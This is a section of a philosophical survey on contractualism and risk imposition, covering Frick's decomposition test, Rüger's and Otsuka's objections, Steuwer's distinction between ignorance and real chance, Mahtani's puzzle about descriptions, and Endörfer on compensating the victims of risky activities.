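Suikkanen reports Frick's reply to the objection that a victim's complaint is stronger when it was certain that there would be a victim. Suppose Clara takes Vaccine 2 when she is the only child at risk, and dies. She had a good bet and lost, so she has no complaint. Now suppose she is one of a million children and dies in the same way. Her complaint could be stronger only because someone else would have died if she had survived, which is a fact about what would have happened to other people. Contractualists don't allow Clara to add other people's losses to her own, and Frick thinks this objection does so indirectly,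 by combining the losses of different people in different possible outcomes.

This seems right when the risks are separate, as in Clara's case. Her death doesn't help anyone else, and her survival would not have endangered anyone else. It is less convincing for Adam and Bill, because the risky medicine helps one boy at the other's expense. If we consider each boy alone, he has a good gamble, but we leave out the conflict between them. Frick can reply that, before the toss, neither boy could cite this conflict as a reason to prefer the egalitarian medicine for himself. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can reply that Teresa is responsible for both boys and already knows that one of them will do badly. The single-person argument doesn't settle this dispute, because one of its premises is that nothing morally important is lost when we consider the boys separately.

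The argument also requires everyone to find the gamble worthwhile. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that judging by expected harm ignores people's different attitudes to risk, so some people could reasonably reject the level of risk it permits. Suppose one very cautious child would value life with a paralysed leg at 9.995. Vaccine 2 is then slightly worse for that child, and ex ante Pareto no longer applies. A contractualist who compares complaints would still choose Vaccine 2, since the cautious child loses only 0.005 and each of the others would lose 1.99 under Vaccine 1. That seems sensible for an epidemic, but it means telling the cautious child that the vaccine was best for the others rather than for her.

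### The decomposition test

The single-person argument also seems to justify Scanlon's forced experiments, because everyone has good prospects before the subjects are known. To avoid this, Frick proposes the *decomposition test*. In Suikkanen's paraphrase, a principle for an activity with several stages is acceptable only if the voluntary actions at every stage are justifiable to each person at the time. People's prospects still provide the justification, but they must be their prospects at that stage, given what anyone knows by then.

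Choosing the experimental subjects by lot passes the test, since nobody yet knows who they will be, but experimenting on them fails it. By then the experimenters face a particular woman who does not want to take part and can expect pain and danger, while each future patient has only a small chance of benefiting from the experiment. Vaccine 2 passes at every stage, because after the injections nobody has to do anything more to the children who are going to die.

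The names-first version of the thousand-person scheme, (e), fails for the same reason as the experiments. When the officials come to collect on Friday, they know that ten particular people will drop from 10 to 1. Each has a complaint of 9, while no one who is safe would lose more than 4 if the officials stopped.

The test is more lenient earlier in the week. On Wednesday, with twenty names on the list, cancelling the scheme would make each of the twenty better off by 2.5 and each of the 980 others worse off by 4. If only the largest complaints are compared, the officials may continue until 16 or fewer names are left, even though the scheme stops being good for everyone once the list has fewer than 33.

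Officials who accept the test know on Monday that they will have to stop before Friday. They therefore can't carry out the scheme, and everyone is left with 10 instead of a prospect worth 13.87. So Frick cannot accept ex ante Pareto without qualification. He can apply it to a single act, such as giving a vaccine, but not to a plan that requires somebody to do something unjustifiable later.

In version (a), one draw picks exactly ten losers, and the result of the test depends on how the draw takes effect. If a clerk reads out ten account numbers and then empties the accounts, this is (e) with a shorter delay. If a computer picks the accounts and empties them in the same instant, there is only one act to justify, and it improves everyone's prospects. It seems odd that carrying out the scheme faster could make it permissible. Frick could reply that in the second case nobody has to act against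 a person they know will lose, which is also true of Vaccine 2. But if the officials can stop the computer after the names appear, letting it finish is a further choice that they would also have to justify.

### Keeping the envelope closed

Officials might also try to pass the test by staying ignorant. Suppose they seal the ten names in an envelope and give it to a machine that will collect the losers' holdings on Friday. As far as anyone knows, each person still has a 99% chance of 14. Steuwer raises the same problem about the pilots who draw lots for one-way missions. If nobody knows which planes carry the bombs, the order to fly still seems to improve every pilot's chances, so Frick's view may permit it.

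Frick has a partial answer. According to Rüger, Frick considers a vaccine that will fail some children because of their genes. A test could identify these children but would be very expensive. Frick thinks we may give the vaccine without testing, because there are limits to how much we must spend on finding out about each child. This suggests that we should find out when doing so is cheap, and opening an envelope costs nothing.

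But it's not clear that someone who judges by prospects can require the officials to open the envelope. If they do, the decomposition test will rule out the scheme and everyone will lose a good prospect, so all thousand people would ask them to leave it closed. Opening it would instead improve everyone's prospects if the officials could use the names to exempt the ten and still raise the others to 14. When the information can only stop the scheme, a duty to obtain it has to rest on something other than people's prospects.

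### The donor and the treat

The test doesn't clearly forbid the killing in the survival lottery if we count only what each person stands to lose, even though the lottery looks like an obvious case for it. Drawing the number is harmless, but the killing has to be justified to the person whose number comes up. That person will die if the surgeons operate, and Y and Z will die if they don't, so the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal. In Scanlon's contractualism, as Rüger notes, such ties are broken by the number of people on each side, which would favour saving the two.

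To forbid the operation, Frick would need to say that a complaint against being killed is stronger than a complaint against not being saved. Contractualists can say this. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon did not base objections on well-being alone, and gave lack of control over one's own body as one example of a reason to object. With that addition the test gives the answer most people want, but the result depends largely on the added claim about bodies, which helps less with a scheme that takes only property.

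Machina's mother, who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, faces a different difficulty. If Abby wins and the mother gives her the treat, Ben has a complaint worth a whole treat. If the mother tosses again, each child has a complaint worth only half a treat, because each could have had the treat for certain. If she judged each stage only by the prospects at that stage, she would keep tossing forever. She can avoid this if Abby can also complain that she was told the winner would get the treat. Being unable to rely on other people's assurances is another of Scanlon's examples of a reason to object.

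The test may also apply after the loss. Once ten people have dropped to 1, refusing to help them is a further decision, and the officials now know whom it affects. Each of the ten has a far larger complaint against the refusal than any winner would have against paying a small share of the cost of helping. A person's good chance on Monday can justify the draw on Frick's view without justifying the officials' refusal to help the following week.

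### Lost test results

Rüger objects to the weight that Frick places on knowing who will lose. Suppose we test all one million children and find that a vaccine will fail exactly a thousand of them because of their genes. Before we can tell anyone, the computer system breaks down and we lose the names. Rüger calls this Vaccine 3*, which differs from Vaccine 3 only in that nobody can identify the thousand. Since each child's expected utility is now 9.99, Frick's reasoning permits it, although he rejects Vaccine 3.

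Rüger thinks the two vaccines deserve the same judgement, because in both cases a thousand children are doomed from the start. He also asks us to suppose there is another vaccine, 3**, which will fail a different thousand children, also unknown. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick 3* at random. Then somebody repairs the computer and we learn whom 3* will fail. Rüger thinks it would clearly be wrong to switch to 3**, since that would just be a second lottery in favour of one group of children over another.

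Frick's view seems to require switching from 3* to 3**, because the thousand children we can now name are certain to die if we use 3*, while with 3** no child we can name would face more than a tiny risk. Yet switching would not save any lives overall. This is a good objection to preferring unnamed victims to named ones when the numbers are equal. It is weaker as an argument that the names are irrelevant to the choice between 3* and Vaccine 1, which would save everyone. Someone could refuse to switch between two equally deadly vaccines and still think that going ahead is harder to justify once we can see which children will die.

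Frick's permission to use 3* also conflicts with the Principle of Full Information. If we knew the names of the thousand, Frick would tell us to use Vaccine 1, whoever they are. We know this before anyone repairs the computer, and he still allows us to use 3*. He therefore has to reject the principle and explain why we may do something we know we would reject if we had the list.

### Twenty-six glass boxes

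Rüger's second case has no epidemic and involves only 26 people, whom a villain has locked in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but flying splinters would permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce their utility from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, the villain will kill everyone.

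A contractualist should save Zeta, who would lose 10 units, when each of the others would lose only half a unit. If the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it.

| Villain shoots at | Person in the weak box | Each of the other 25 | Expected utility for each hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak box | 0 | 10 | 9.62 |
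| The 25 strong boxes | 10 | 9.5 | 9.52 |

Shooting at the weak box is now better for every hostage in expectation, so Frick's view requires you to let the person inside die. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this difference. The verdict also depends on the number of hostages. With 20, each has better prospects if the villain shoots at the strong boxes. With 21 the options are equally good, and with 22 or more, everyone has better prospects if he shoots at the weak box. Yet adding hostages doesn't make anyone's disfigurement worse, and Rüger thinks that letting their number decide is exactly the sort of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid.

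Frick could accept the conclusion and point out that the aim stated in his article's subtitle is to "count the numbers without aggregating". The numbers matter here only because they affect each person's own risk. Rüger concedes that it would partly beg the question to assume that this is wrong, and also that the hostages would choose the weak box if you could ask them. If all 26 shouted from inside their opaque boxes that you should choose the weak one, it would be hard to insist on disfiguring 25 of them against their wishes. But their actual request would then be a large part of your justification, and the case is more troubling if they are asleep and you have only a calculation.

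Another reply is that the gamble isn't in everyone's interest, because somebody is already in the weak box. Rüger thinks Frick can't use this reply, because Frick treats probabilities as measures of what we know, and if a hidden fact about the boxes matters, so does the hidden fact about the children's genes. Mahtani argues in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* that "better in advance for everyone" is not well defined, because it can depend on how we pick people out. Shooting at the weak box improves every hostage's prospects if we list them by name, but if we list them by where they are, it is certain to kill "the person in the weak box", whose interests conflict with everyone else's.

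Frick therefore needs a reason to prefer the list of names. One possible reason is that Ann wants to know what your choice means for her, and as far as she can tell, she probably isn't in the weak box. Steuwer replies to this kind of defence that contractualists care whether an act is justifiable to a person, and it can be justifiable to them even if nobody can identify them and speak to them. The person has a complaint because they are in the weak box, not because of their name. This seems to be the better answer when the victim's fate is already fixed. It doesn't apply to Vaccine 2 if the deaths depend on real chance, since there is then no doomed child to describe.

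### Jones and the hundred miners

Frick also argues for giving priority to people we can identify. In his example, as Rüger presents it, a miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. We could instead use the money to make the mine safer for a hundred other workers, reducing each one's risk of dying in an accident from 3% to 1%. The safety measures would save two lives on average. But if we had to choose between saving Jones from certain death and reducing just one other man's risk from 3% to 1%, we would obviously save Jones. Each of the hundred has no stronger claim than that man, so Frick concludes that we should save Jones.

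Frick thinks that someone who judges by outcomes would have to let Jones die, because two lives outweigh one. Rüger answers that there is only about a 60% chance that at least two of the hundred would die without the safety measures, and that an outcome theorist can take this into account. Rüger also points out that Jones has priority because his claim is stronger than anyone else's, not simply because we know who he is. Frick's argument about Jones therefore does not support his position on the opaque boxes, where all 26 hostages have the same prospects and nobody's claim is stronger.

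It explains why the officials can't finish version (e) of the scheme. On Friday, each of the ten, like Jones, faces a certain loss larger than anything another person stands to lose.

### Contractualism as one part of morality

The example of Jones becomes uncomfortable for Frick if a thousand other miners are at risk instead of a hundred. Saving him would then lead to about twenty deaths on average, but no other individual would have as strong a claim. Frick admits that his view "goes too far" here. He suggests that contractualism describes only one part of morality, and that the much greater loss of life can also matter.

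Rüger finds this suspiciously convenient, since a theory is hard to test if it can borrow another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer. People who judge by outcomes could also borrow one. They could say that the children who die have the strongest complaints against Vaccine 2, but that preventing a million paralysed legs matters more than avoiding those complaints. On Rüger's figures, the children lose 2 million units compared with full health under Vaccine 1, and about 10,000 under Vaccine 2. If this reply is allowed, the intuition that we should use Vaccine 2 no longer shows that we should judge by prospects.

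Suikkanen tries to reach the same answer without borrowing. In his version of contractualism, people can complain about both the harm they suffer and the risks they were exposed to. A child whom Vaccine 1 paralyses can object to the paralysis and to having been almost certain to suffer it. If risks are given enough weight, this combined complaint can outweigh that of a child who dies after running a very small risk. But this comes close to counting the paralysis twice, and it is hard to believe that a paralysed child has a stronger complaint than a dead one.

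Steuwer defends the idea that contractualism is only part of morality by comparing it with how many philosophers treat rights. They think it is wrong to violate one person's rights for a somewhat better result, but that doing so may be permissible if it is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Few people regard that exception as ad hoc. A limit on how many unidentified people we may leave to die for the sake of one identified person could be an exception of the same kind.

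This is a reasonable answer about the thousand miners, but it doesn't help with the opaque boxes. Shooting at the weak box leaves the hostages with a total well-being of 250, compared with 247.5 if the villain shoots at the others, so concern for the total reinforces Frick's verdict. To reach the opposite verdict, he would have to add some concern for equality or for whoever does worst. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject ex ante Pareto because of such a concern, and he would then have to explain why it should count for the hostages and not for Adam and Bill.

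The exception could also weaken the decomposition test. If a large enough loss of life can outweigh Jones's claim, the scheme's large total gain might outweigh the claims of ten known losers, and the officials could go ahead on Friday. But if the exception is only for catastrophes, as Steuwer's comparison suggests, it doesn't allow them to continue, because nobody faces a catastrophe if they stop.

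## 2015 to 2025: Otsuka and the complaint of the victim nobody can name

On Frick's view, officials may adopt a scheme that is certain to ruin someone, as long as no one they can identify is certain to be ruined. In *Risking Life and Limb* (2015), Otsuka argued that this gives too much weight to whether the victim can be identified. On his view, we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by the much smaller chance that any particular person will. He uses a sequence of three cases to argue for this, which Steuwer retells.

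### A leg in Florida or a life in California

In the case called *Dust*, a comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of Americans unless the government acts. One way of stopping it will release a hazard over Florida that will cause a man called Bob Johnson to lose his leg. The other will release a cloud of dust over California. Exactly one of the forty million Californians has a gene that makes the dust lethal, and nobody knows who it is.

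Most people think the government should choose Florida, because a life matters more than a leg. But as far as anyone knows, each Californian has only a 1 in 40 million risk of dying, similar to the risk of crossing a road or swimming in the sea. If we discount each Californian's complaint by the improbability of death, it becomes trivial, and much weaker than Bob's complaint about an injury he is certain to suffer.

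Contractualists can't generally allow us to add up small complaints, even when, as here, forty million of them together amount to one certain death. In an example of Scanlon's, a man in a television transmitter room is suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people were watching, their total annoyance would outweigh his pain, yet we clearly should free him.

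Otsuka points out another difference between the two cases. No viewer suffers more than a little annoyance, whereas in Dust one particular Californian will suffer the whole harm, although we don't know who. That person's complaint against certain death outweighs Bob's complaint about his leg.

This seems right. If a laboratory identified the carrier of the gene an hour before the release, that person would be in no more danger. The same point undermines a defence of version (c) of the thousand-person scheme, the hidden fact. Officials might tell one of the ten that she had a 99% chance of gaining, but she never had that chance.

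### The wheel and the guns

In *Wheel*, the alternative to Bob's leg is a giant roulette wheel in the sky, which will release one ball and kill exactly one Californian. The wheel is truly random, so nothing about the world before the spin settles who will die. Each Californian's risk is again 1 in 40 million, but it is now a *real chance*, which would remain even if we knew everything about the past. Before a coin is tossed, for example, the real chance of heads is one half. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, we would still say "one half", but only because we haven't looked.

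Otsuka would still choose Florida. We know that the wheel would kill somebody if it spun, and that person's death would be just as bad even though the victim could have been someone else. If the government chooses Florida, the wheel never spins, and there may be no fact about whom it would have killed. Otsuka thinks this doesn't weaken the case for preventing the greater harm either.

*Guns* replaces the wheel with forty million guns, one aimed at each Californian. Each gun independently has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there might be none or several. The chance of at least one death is 63%, of at least two 26%, and of at least three 8%. Otsuka holds that we should prevent the greatest expected harm here too, even though we don't know who would die or how many.

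Versions (a) and (b) of the scheme differ in much the same way as Wheel and Guns. Somebody is certain to lose in (a), and in (b) the chance that somebody loses is 99.996%. Discounting a loser's complaint of 9 by that chance reduces it only to 8.9996, while nobody would have a complaint of more than 4 if the officials dropped the scheme. On Otsuka's principle, the difference between (a) and (b) is therefore negligible.

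But like the villager with the mine detector, Bob runs none of the risk that the others face. Otsuka's cases are strong evidence that we shouldn't ignore an unnamed victim. They don't settle how much the good chance of benefiting that the victim had counts in favour of a scheme.

### Steuwer's line between ignorance and chance

Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust but not about Wheel or Guns. On Steuwer's view, *objective ex ante contractualism*, we discount a complaint when the harm depends on real chance, but not when we are merely ignorant of whom it will affect. To apply the view, we describe people by facts already settled when we act and ask what real chance of harm each person faces.

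In Dust, "the Californian with the gene" refers to the same person whatever happens next, and the dust is certain to kill that person. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could be any Californian. Nobody faces more than a 1 in 40 million chance of death, so the government may spin the wheel and save Bob's leg.

To explain why this matters, Steuwer imagines a president justifying each choice to its victim. She can address the Californian with the gene without knowing their name. But if she addresses the wheel's victim before the spin, she isn't yet speaking to anyone. If she chooses Florida instead and Bob asks for whose sake he lost his leg, there will never be an answer.

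Bob's question is less damaging than it sounds. Railings on a bridge could be worth their cost even if the city can never say whom they saved, and even if there is no fact about who would have fallen.

Steuwer has a better argument, about what each Californian would have to do for Bob. Suppose Bob will lose his leg unless a passer-by calls an ambulance, and the call creates a tiny risk that the ambulance will skid and kill the caller. She should call anyway. If she isn't allowed to avoid such a risk by letting Bob lose his leg, it is hard to see how she could complain that the government didn't do so for her.

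This works well for one caller. It is less clear that all forty million Californians should make such calls if that were the only way to save one leg, since we would then expect someone to die. Steuwer would say that each of them still has the same duty as the single caller. Otsuka can reply that a death, which is only a remote possibility with one call, becomes likely with forty million.

Steuwer supports the distinction between *luckless* and *doomed* victims with John Broome's observation that someone who misses out on a scarce good has a greater complaint if they never had any chance of getting it. For example, a lottery that gives a prize to the person with the earliest birthday in the year looks open if nobody knows anyone else's birthday, but only one person could ever have won. Steuwer thinks the same is true of harms, so the wheel's luckless victim has a weaker complaint than the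 doomed carrier of the gene.

This gives some support to ex ante compensation, because a person's complaint about losing may be weaker if they really could have won. It doesn't follow that the chance cancels the complaint.

### If the world is deterministic

Steuwer's distinction would be useless in practice if there were no real chances. If the laws of physics and the past fix everything that happens, every victim seems doomed.

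Steuwer replies that whether an event is a matter of chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A complete description of every particle might determine how a coin will land, but a complete history of people, coins and other large objects would not. Decisions about risk belong to the level of large objects, because we can choose to toss a coin but not to toss it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. On this account, most road accidents and plane crashes involve real chance, while a death caused by an undetected gene does not.

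Officials can use the distinction in this reply, but a loser might not find it comforting. If the state of the particles had already determined that she would lose, she could say that she never had an opportunity to win, whatever was true at the level of coins.

The distinction also makes what the government may do depend on timing. Suppose the government spins the wheel behind a curtain on Monday and decides on Tuesday whether to release the ball. By Tuesday the victim is doomed, so Steuwer's view requires the government to choose Florida. If it decides on Monday and spins the wheel on Tuesday, it may choose California. In both cases the odds are the same and one person dies. Steuwer would accept this difference, for the same reason that it was wrong to order pilots onto one-way missions after a draw had settled who would die. But the pilots' commanders were sending particular men to their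 deaths, and it is harder to believe that a curtain and one day's delay determine whether the government may choose California.

Suppose instead that the wheel releases ten balls and kills ten people. Each Californian's risk is still only 1 in 4 million, so Steuwer's view still favours saving Bob's leg, which many people will find hard to accept. Steuwer compares this with a vaccine that would spare every Californian a two-month limp but give each of them a 1 in 4 million chance of dying from it. The vaccine would also cause ten deaths on average, and most people would allow it.

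These judgements can form a cycle. We prefer preventing the limps to saving the ten, and saving the ten to saving Bob's leg. But contractualists who refuse to add up limps will prefer saving Bob's leg to preventing the limps. Steuwer avoids the cycle by giving up the judgement that we should save the ten from the wheel, since no individual among the forty million has a complaint as strong as Bob's.

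Another possible explanation is that the vaccine is acceptable because those who run the risk also expect to benefit. Steuwer doubts this, because the vaccine would still seem acceptable if it did nothing for a small group of people whom we couldn't identify. That is a reason to doubt that everyone must benefit, but not to think that a widely shared benefit is irrelevant. In the thousand-person scheme, the benefit is the main thing the officials have to offer.

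### Ann and the person with the gene

Frick wants to list people by name, while Steuwer would list them by whatever has already settled their fate. As with the opaque boxes, the choice of description can change people's prospects. If Ann is one of the ten in version (c), her prospect is worth 13.87 when we think of her as Ann, but only 1 when we think of her as a person with the gene. This is why Mahtani thinks the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete.

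In Mahtani's example, a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients on the way, Alice and Belinda. Reception reports that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. The doctor knows that these are her two patients but not which is Alice and which is Belinda. Either patient would gain 10 from a full dose, 4 from half a dose, and 0 from none. The doctor can give the full dose to the first to arrive or split it between the two.

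| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the doctor thinks of her two patients as Alice and Belinda, ex ante Pareto requires her to give the full dose to the first to arrive. But if she thinks of the same two women as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, the principle doesn't apply, because under those names their interests conflict.

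Mahtani objects that choosing the most relevant description of each person requires a further moral judgement about what is relevant, when the principle was supposed to depend only on each person's prospects. We can't rely on proper names either, since we could give the name "Frank" to whoever satisfies any description we like. Mahtani therefore considers two readings that don't single out any one way of describing people.

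On the *subvaluationist* reading, one option is better than another in advance if there is at least one way of describing people on which it is better for some and worse for none. This is far too permissive. Suppose officials take from ten people they have chosen by name, leaving each with 1, and raise the other 990 to 14. If we write everyone's name on a card, shuffle the cards and lay them face down, the person on any given card could be any of the thousand, so that person's prospect is worth 13.87. Described by their cards, all thousand people expect to gain, so on this reading the scheme is better in advance.

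The same trick works for almost any policy that raises the expected total, because shuffling gives every card an equal share of that total. Mahtani shows that this reading makes ex ante Pareto practically equivalent to utilitarianism. The result resembles Harsanyi's equal-chance argument, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine not knowing who they are.

On the *supervaluationist* reading, which Mahtani prefers, the option must pass the same test under every way of describing people. Version (a) fails because the person described as "the first person the draw picks" is certain to drop to 1. Version (c) fails once we describe someone as "the oldest person with the gene". Even version (b) fails if we describe people by how they rank in the final outcome, since whoever ranks last will almost certainly have lost.

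Version (d), the shared fate, passes because everyone always ends up equally well off, so each person's prospect is worth 13.87 under any description. Mahtani argues that, in realistic cases, the principle avoids the problem of rival descriptions only if people's positions match in this way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve left cases with matching positions out of their attack on the principle.

The problem may be smaller if we use real chances. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, says it arises only when probabilities measure ignorance. If Alice is Ms Smith, then Ms Smith faces every real chance that Alice faces. And if the risks in version (b) are truly random, nobody is yet "the person at the bottom of the ranking", so that description gives no one a bad prospect, and everyone's prospect is still 13.87.

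This is a good reply for Steuwer, but it doesn't defend the principle in the form most people use, where probabilities reflect the decision-maker's evidence. The reply also makes the principle harder to apply, because officials often know how frequently something goes wrong without knowing whether the cause is a random event or an undetected fact about the people concerned.

### Gas

Steuwer defends an alternative to Otsuka's view, and also argues that people who judge by outcomes have two aims they can't always combine. One is to discount a complaint by the chance that there will be somebody to make it. In Guns, we imagine ranking the Californians from worst-off to best-off after the guns have fired. The person ranked first has a 63% chance of being dead, the second 26%, and so on, and we discount their complaints accordingly.

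The other aim is *equal treatment for equal statistical loss*, which means treating options alike if they have the same expected number of deaths. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros rejects this, comparing an option that is certain to kill one person with one that has a 50% chance of killing one, a 25% chance of killing two and a 25% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but Tadros prefers the uncertain option because it might kill nobody. Steuwer replies that this counts a second death for less than the first, although it is just as bad for the person who dies.

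In *Gas*, these aims conflict. The government can save Bob's leg by releasing a gas, but there is a 1 in 40 million chance that the gas will turn toxic and kill every Californian.

| Case | At least one death | At least two | At least three | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guns | 63% | 26% | 8% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

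Equal treatment requires us to judge Gas like Wheel, so if spinning the wheel is wrong, releasing the gas is too. But the chance that Gas will produce a victim is only 1 in 40 million. Discounted by that chance, even the worst-off Californian's complaint is trivial, and Bob's is far stronger. We could still reject the gas by adding up forty million trivial complaints, but we refused to add up complaints that small when they came from football fans.

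Otsuka's own position has both aims, since it discounts complaints by the chance that someone will suffer but also favours preventing the greatest expected harm. Otsuka could say that a tiny risk of death is a more serious kind of complaint than annoyance about a football match, and that we may add up only the risks of death. Steuwer answers that ex ante contractualists could then add up the tiny risks in Wheel and reach Otsuka's verdict without judging by outcomes.

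That answer is fair, but if adding up small risks is acceptable, Steuwer loses much of the reason for letting the wheel spin. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues, against the most popular versions of both views, that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of harm to a very large number of people. This will appeal to anyone who is unwilling to risk harm to the whole population of California to save one person's leg.

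### Complaints from people who may not exist

An alternative is to give up equal treatment. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that contractualists who judge by outcomes have to do so anyway. Suppose you must choose between two acts:

- *Gun.* You aim a revolver at a person and pull the trigger once. One of its six chambers is loaded, and somebody has already spun the cylinder.
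- *Box.* You destroy an opaque box. There is a one in six chance that someone is inside.

The expected number of deaths is one sixth in both cases, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box. Contractualism requires us to justify our acts to actual people. In Gun we know we owe someone a justification, while in Box there may be nobody to justify ourselves to. If the box is occupied, both people have equally strong complaints and either choice is justifiable. If it is empty and you fire the gun, you endanger a real person for no one's benefit. Destroying the box therefore avoids any risk of acting unjustifiably.

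The distinction between ignorance and real chance can't explain this preference, since the bullet's position and the contents of the box are already fixed. Zameska adds that it would still be right to destroy the box if a truly random device controlled the gun.

The argument relies on the claim that an empty box can't justify anything. But firefighters who break down a door because they reasonably believe someone inside may need help can justify the damage to the owner, even if the house turns out to be empty. Similarly, it seems you could cite the chance that the box is occupied to the person in front of the gun.

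Zameska's view also seems to imply that you should destroy the box even if there is a one in six chance that it contains a hundred people. Zameska accepts that this is implausible but attributes it to contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints. For cases where the possible harms differ in size, Zameska suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that anyone is in a position to make it. This discount would make almost no difference to the scheme, because versions (a) and (c) are certain to produce losers and version (b) is nearly certain to.

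### Wrong acts and wrong decisions

Suikkanen lists Holm (2018) with Otsuka and Rüger among the defenders of judging by outcomes. Holm distinguishes whether an act is wrong from whether it is wrong to decide on it. If a vaccine kills a child, the child's complaint can make it wrong to have given the vaccine. The probability of a death matters because we use it beforehand to judge what we should decide. For Otsuka, by contrast, that probability affects the strength of the complaint itself.

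This gives people who judge by outcomes a reply to Frick's single-person argument. Frick assumed that we do nothing wrong if we give a lone child the vaccine with the best prospects and she dies. If the distinction is sound, we may have made the right decision and she may still have a full complaint against what we did. We then can't assume that her complaint disappears when she is the only child involved, so we can't use her case to show that a million similar complaints disappear.

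The distinction fits some ordinary judgements. A drunk driver who gets home safely made a terrible decision but did not injure anyone. If the officials ran version (b) and by extraordinary luck nobody lost, they could likewise have decided wrongly without giving anyone a complaint about a loss. It is less plausible that a surgeon acts wrongly whenever a patient dies in a sensible operation. The officials also have to decide before they know the outcome, so they still need a rule for acting on probabilities, which brings back most of the dispute between Otsuka and Frick.

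### Three views of the thousand-person scheme

Frick, Otsuka and Steuwer did not discuss the thousand-person scheme, so the verdicts in this table are the report's application of their views. The verdicts are based only on comparing the strongest individual complaints on each side, assuming that nobody has actually consented.

| | (a) One draw picks ten losers | (b) Separate 1% risks | (c) A hidden fact fixes the ten |
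|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | Acceptable if the draw itself imposes the losses; unacceptable if officials must then act against known losers | Acceptable, since everyone expects to gain 3.87 | Acceptable if identifying the ten is impossible or too expensive |
| Otsuka | Unacceptable, since losses of 9 are certain | Unacceptable, since a loss of 9 is almost certain | Unacceptable, since losses of 9 are certain |
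| Steuwer | Acceptable if the draw is truly random and itself imposes the losses; otherwise unacceptable | Acceptable if the risks are real chances | Unacceptable, since ten people are already bound to lose 9 |

Steuwer's verdict on (a) needs a qualification, because the 2020 thesis adds that people can object in advance to a risk that somebody else will gain at their expense. That objection could be decisive when the expected benefit is small, as for Adam and Bill, who each expect to gain only 0.025 from the risky medicine. It probably isn't decisive when everyone expects to gain 3.87 and has only a 1% chance of losing.

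The unfavourable verdicts also depend on refusing to add complaints together. Steuwer accepts *limited aggregation*, on which many complaints can together outweigh a stronger one if they are close enough to it in strength. If a complaint of 4 is close enough to a complaint of 9, the complaints of the 990 people who would miss out on a gain could outweigh those of the ten who would lose, and the scheme might be acceptable even in version (c). But the same reasoning would allow officials to take from ten people they had chosen by name, unless those people could also object that the holdings were theirs.

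## 2015 to 2025: what is owed to the losers afterwards

Even if Frick is right that officials may run the scheme, it doesn't follow that they may leave the ten losers at 1. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why people who suffer from useful but risky activities should get proper compensation.

### Fifty cents for an arm

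Endörfer borrows the main example from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. A piece of an aeroplane comes loose and falls on his field, and he loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, so we should expect about ten victims. In this case the passengers get all the benefits, whereas in the scheme each of the thousand people has a good chance of gaining.

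Ex ante contractualists permit flying anyway, because a one-in-a-million risk is a much smaller burden than giving up air travel. They can also explain why people like Jeb should get compensation. It improves the prospects of everyone under the flight paths, so if it is cheap to provide, those people can reject a rule that permits flying without it.

The difficulty is what form the compensation should take. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate a victim, in Robert Nozick's sense of leaving them no worse off than if the accident had never happened. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each victim, or they could pay 50 cents to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing more to the victims. Both policies have an expected cost of $5 million and an expected value of 50 cents to each person at risk. A risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the first, and would choose the second if the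 payment rose to $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that we owe him nothing for his arm because he has already had his 50 cents. Posner's claim that a good chance is itself compensation also implies that we owe the losers nothing, even though they have not received even the 50 cents.

Most people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that someone with ordinary risk aversion would still give it up for a large enough payment, perhaps $10,000. Paying everyone that much would cost $100 billion, but contractualists can't object to the total because they can consider only what each contributor pays, which may be modest if there are enough contributors.

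This answer leaves out a better offer. If the risk of injury is one in a million, anyone even slightly risk-averse would prefer $9,999.50 and a promise of $500,000 if injured to $10,000 and no promise, and the two offers cost the same. So ex ante contractualists can usually justify insuring people like Jeb. But this justification depends on people wanting the insurance beforehand, and it fails when they want it only weakly. If administering the insurance cost a dollar per person, many people facing that risk would sensibly take the dollar instead. On the ex ante view, we would then owe Jeb nothing more for his arm, so Endörfer's objection still applies to cases like this.

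Another reply is that we have a general duty to help people in serious trouble when we can do so without much sacrifice, whether or not anybody has wronged them. Endörfer thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If the duty covers only first aid and a drive to hospital, Jeb still has no prosthesis and has lost much of his income. If it is generous enough to be worth $500,000 to him, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, because its victims will have no serious complaint left. Ex ante contractualism then loses what seemed to be its main advantage, that it forbids less than its rival.

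Frick could accept the generous version with little change to his view, since his decomposition test may already require help for Jeb, as it may for the ten losers. Even if the two views agreed about Jeb, they would still disagree about vaccines, because the children who do worst under Vaccine 2 die and no amount of aid would remove their complaints.

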